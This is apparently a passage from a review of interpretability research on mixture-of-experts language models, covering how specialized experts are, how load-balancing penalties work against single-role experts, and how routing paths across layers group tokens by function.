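### How unrelated are an expert's roles?

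Lasy and colleagues took each expert's 20 most predictive features, had a language model describe them, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. They argued that if an expert had a single subject, its features should all fall into one cluster. Each expert's features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 expected for random features.

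Experts are therefore less specialized than the single-subject account predicts but more so than chance. The prediction of one cluster per expert is too strict, because only 50 clusters cover all of language and a subject as broad as medicine could easily occupy several. An expert devoted to medicine would then count as mixed. This does not easily explain individual examples such as an expert that responds to both medical conditions and electronic components.

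Another test used the Pile, a large collection of texts from sources such as GitHub and PubMed. In gpt-oss-20b, most experts received tokens from each source roughly in proportion to its share of the collection. Mixtral's developers also saw little specialization by topic in 2024. These results are evidence against experts for broad subjects, but not against the narrow roles that Herbst and colleagues describe, because an expert for closing brackets or joining clauses could be useful in every source.

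The two groups' scores are closer than they look. Always answering yes scores 0.67 on the balanced test that Herbst and colleagues used, but 0.26 on RouterInterp's. Herbst and colleagues also took their passages from the moments when an expert had its largest effect, while RouterInterp's test covers any passage in which the router selected the expert. An expert may have one conspicuous role and many minor ones, in which case a description of the conspicuous role would do well on the first test and badly on the second. Consistent with this, the method of Herbst and colleagues described 19% of OLMoE's experts so narrowly that the descriptions scored zero on RouterInterp's test.

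Lasy and colleagues argue that removing experts can show that an expert takes part in a behavior, but not that it does nothing else. They make this point about work in which researchers removed half of a model's experts and kept most of its coding ability, and other work in which disabling a few experts switched a model's safety refusals on or off.

Models designed for interpretability don't fully avoid the problem. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) uses very small experts, each restricted to a single output direction, and still identifies only 15% of them as specialists in a category such as time, geography or emotion. The training recipe may matter more than the type of router. In *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025), a model with 256 experts developed similarly coherent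 groups of tokens whether its router was linear or compared angles, as long as the training recipe was the same.

### The effect of load balancing

Without a balancing penalty, a router tends to send almost all its input to a few experts, much as the vowel classifiers of 1991 ended up using only two or three. Developers therefore usually add a load-balancing penalty that encourages the router to use all the experts equally, but this works against each expert having a single role.

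OLMoE selects eight of 64 experts for each token, so with an even load each expert would process 12.5% of all tokens. Closing LaTeX brackets make up far less than an eighth of ordinary text, so an expert with that role must either receive much less than its share or process other kinds of tokens as well. Herbst and colleagues note that real loads are uneven, so both probably happen. The balancing penalty also makes usage a poor measure of an expert's importance, because it pushes experts with rare and common roles towards the same number of tokens.

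Lasy and colleagues give a different argument, based on training batches. The penalty applies to the tokens in a batch, and a single document is mostly about one subject. If a batch contains only a few subjects, the router can balance the load only by spreading each subject over many experts, which prevents any expert from specializing in it. The argument is weaker for large batches, and OLMoE's batches contain four million tokens. OpenAI hasn't published the batch size for gpt-oss. None of these studies compared the same model trained with and without balancing, which would be the direct test.

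Lasy and colleagues think that giving an expert unrelated roles would be useful even without the penalty. Text seldom requires knowledge of both C directives and spices at once, so one expert can store both with little interference. Two related subjects would come up together more often and compete for the same units.

### Following a token through several layers

Even if one expert has many roles, the sequence of experts that a token passes through may identify the token's function. Ye and colleagues followed 500 instances of the same colon token through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The routes differed visibly depending on whether the colon marked a type in Python code, introduced a clause or separated hours from minutes.

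Researchers recorded the top-scoring expert in each of nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish. Tokens that had the same top-scoring expert in all nine layers often had related meanings. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning, and another contained brand names in different scripts.

Coherent groups are less surprising than they seem, because nine layers with 32 experts each allow about 35 trillion routes. Two tokens that match in all nine layers probably have very similar hidden states, and almost any fine enough division of similar states would look coherent. Ye and colleagues partly addressed this by clustering the visible part, the blind part and the whole hidden state in the same way. A language model rated at least 95% of the clusters interpretable in each case, so the ratings don't show that the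 routing signal is more interpretable than the rest. However, ten tokens from a cluster included an average of 1.1 distinct tokens for the blind part, 1.4 for the whole hidden state and 4.3 for the visible part. The routing signal therefore groups different words that have a similar function, which neither a list of an expert's most frequent tokens nor a single expert's label would reveal.
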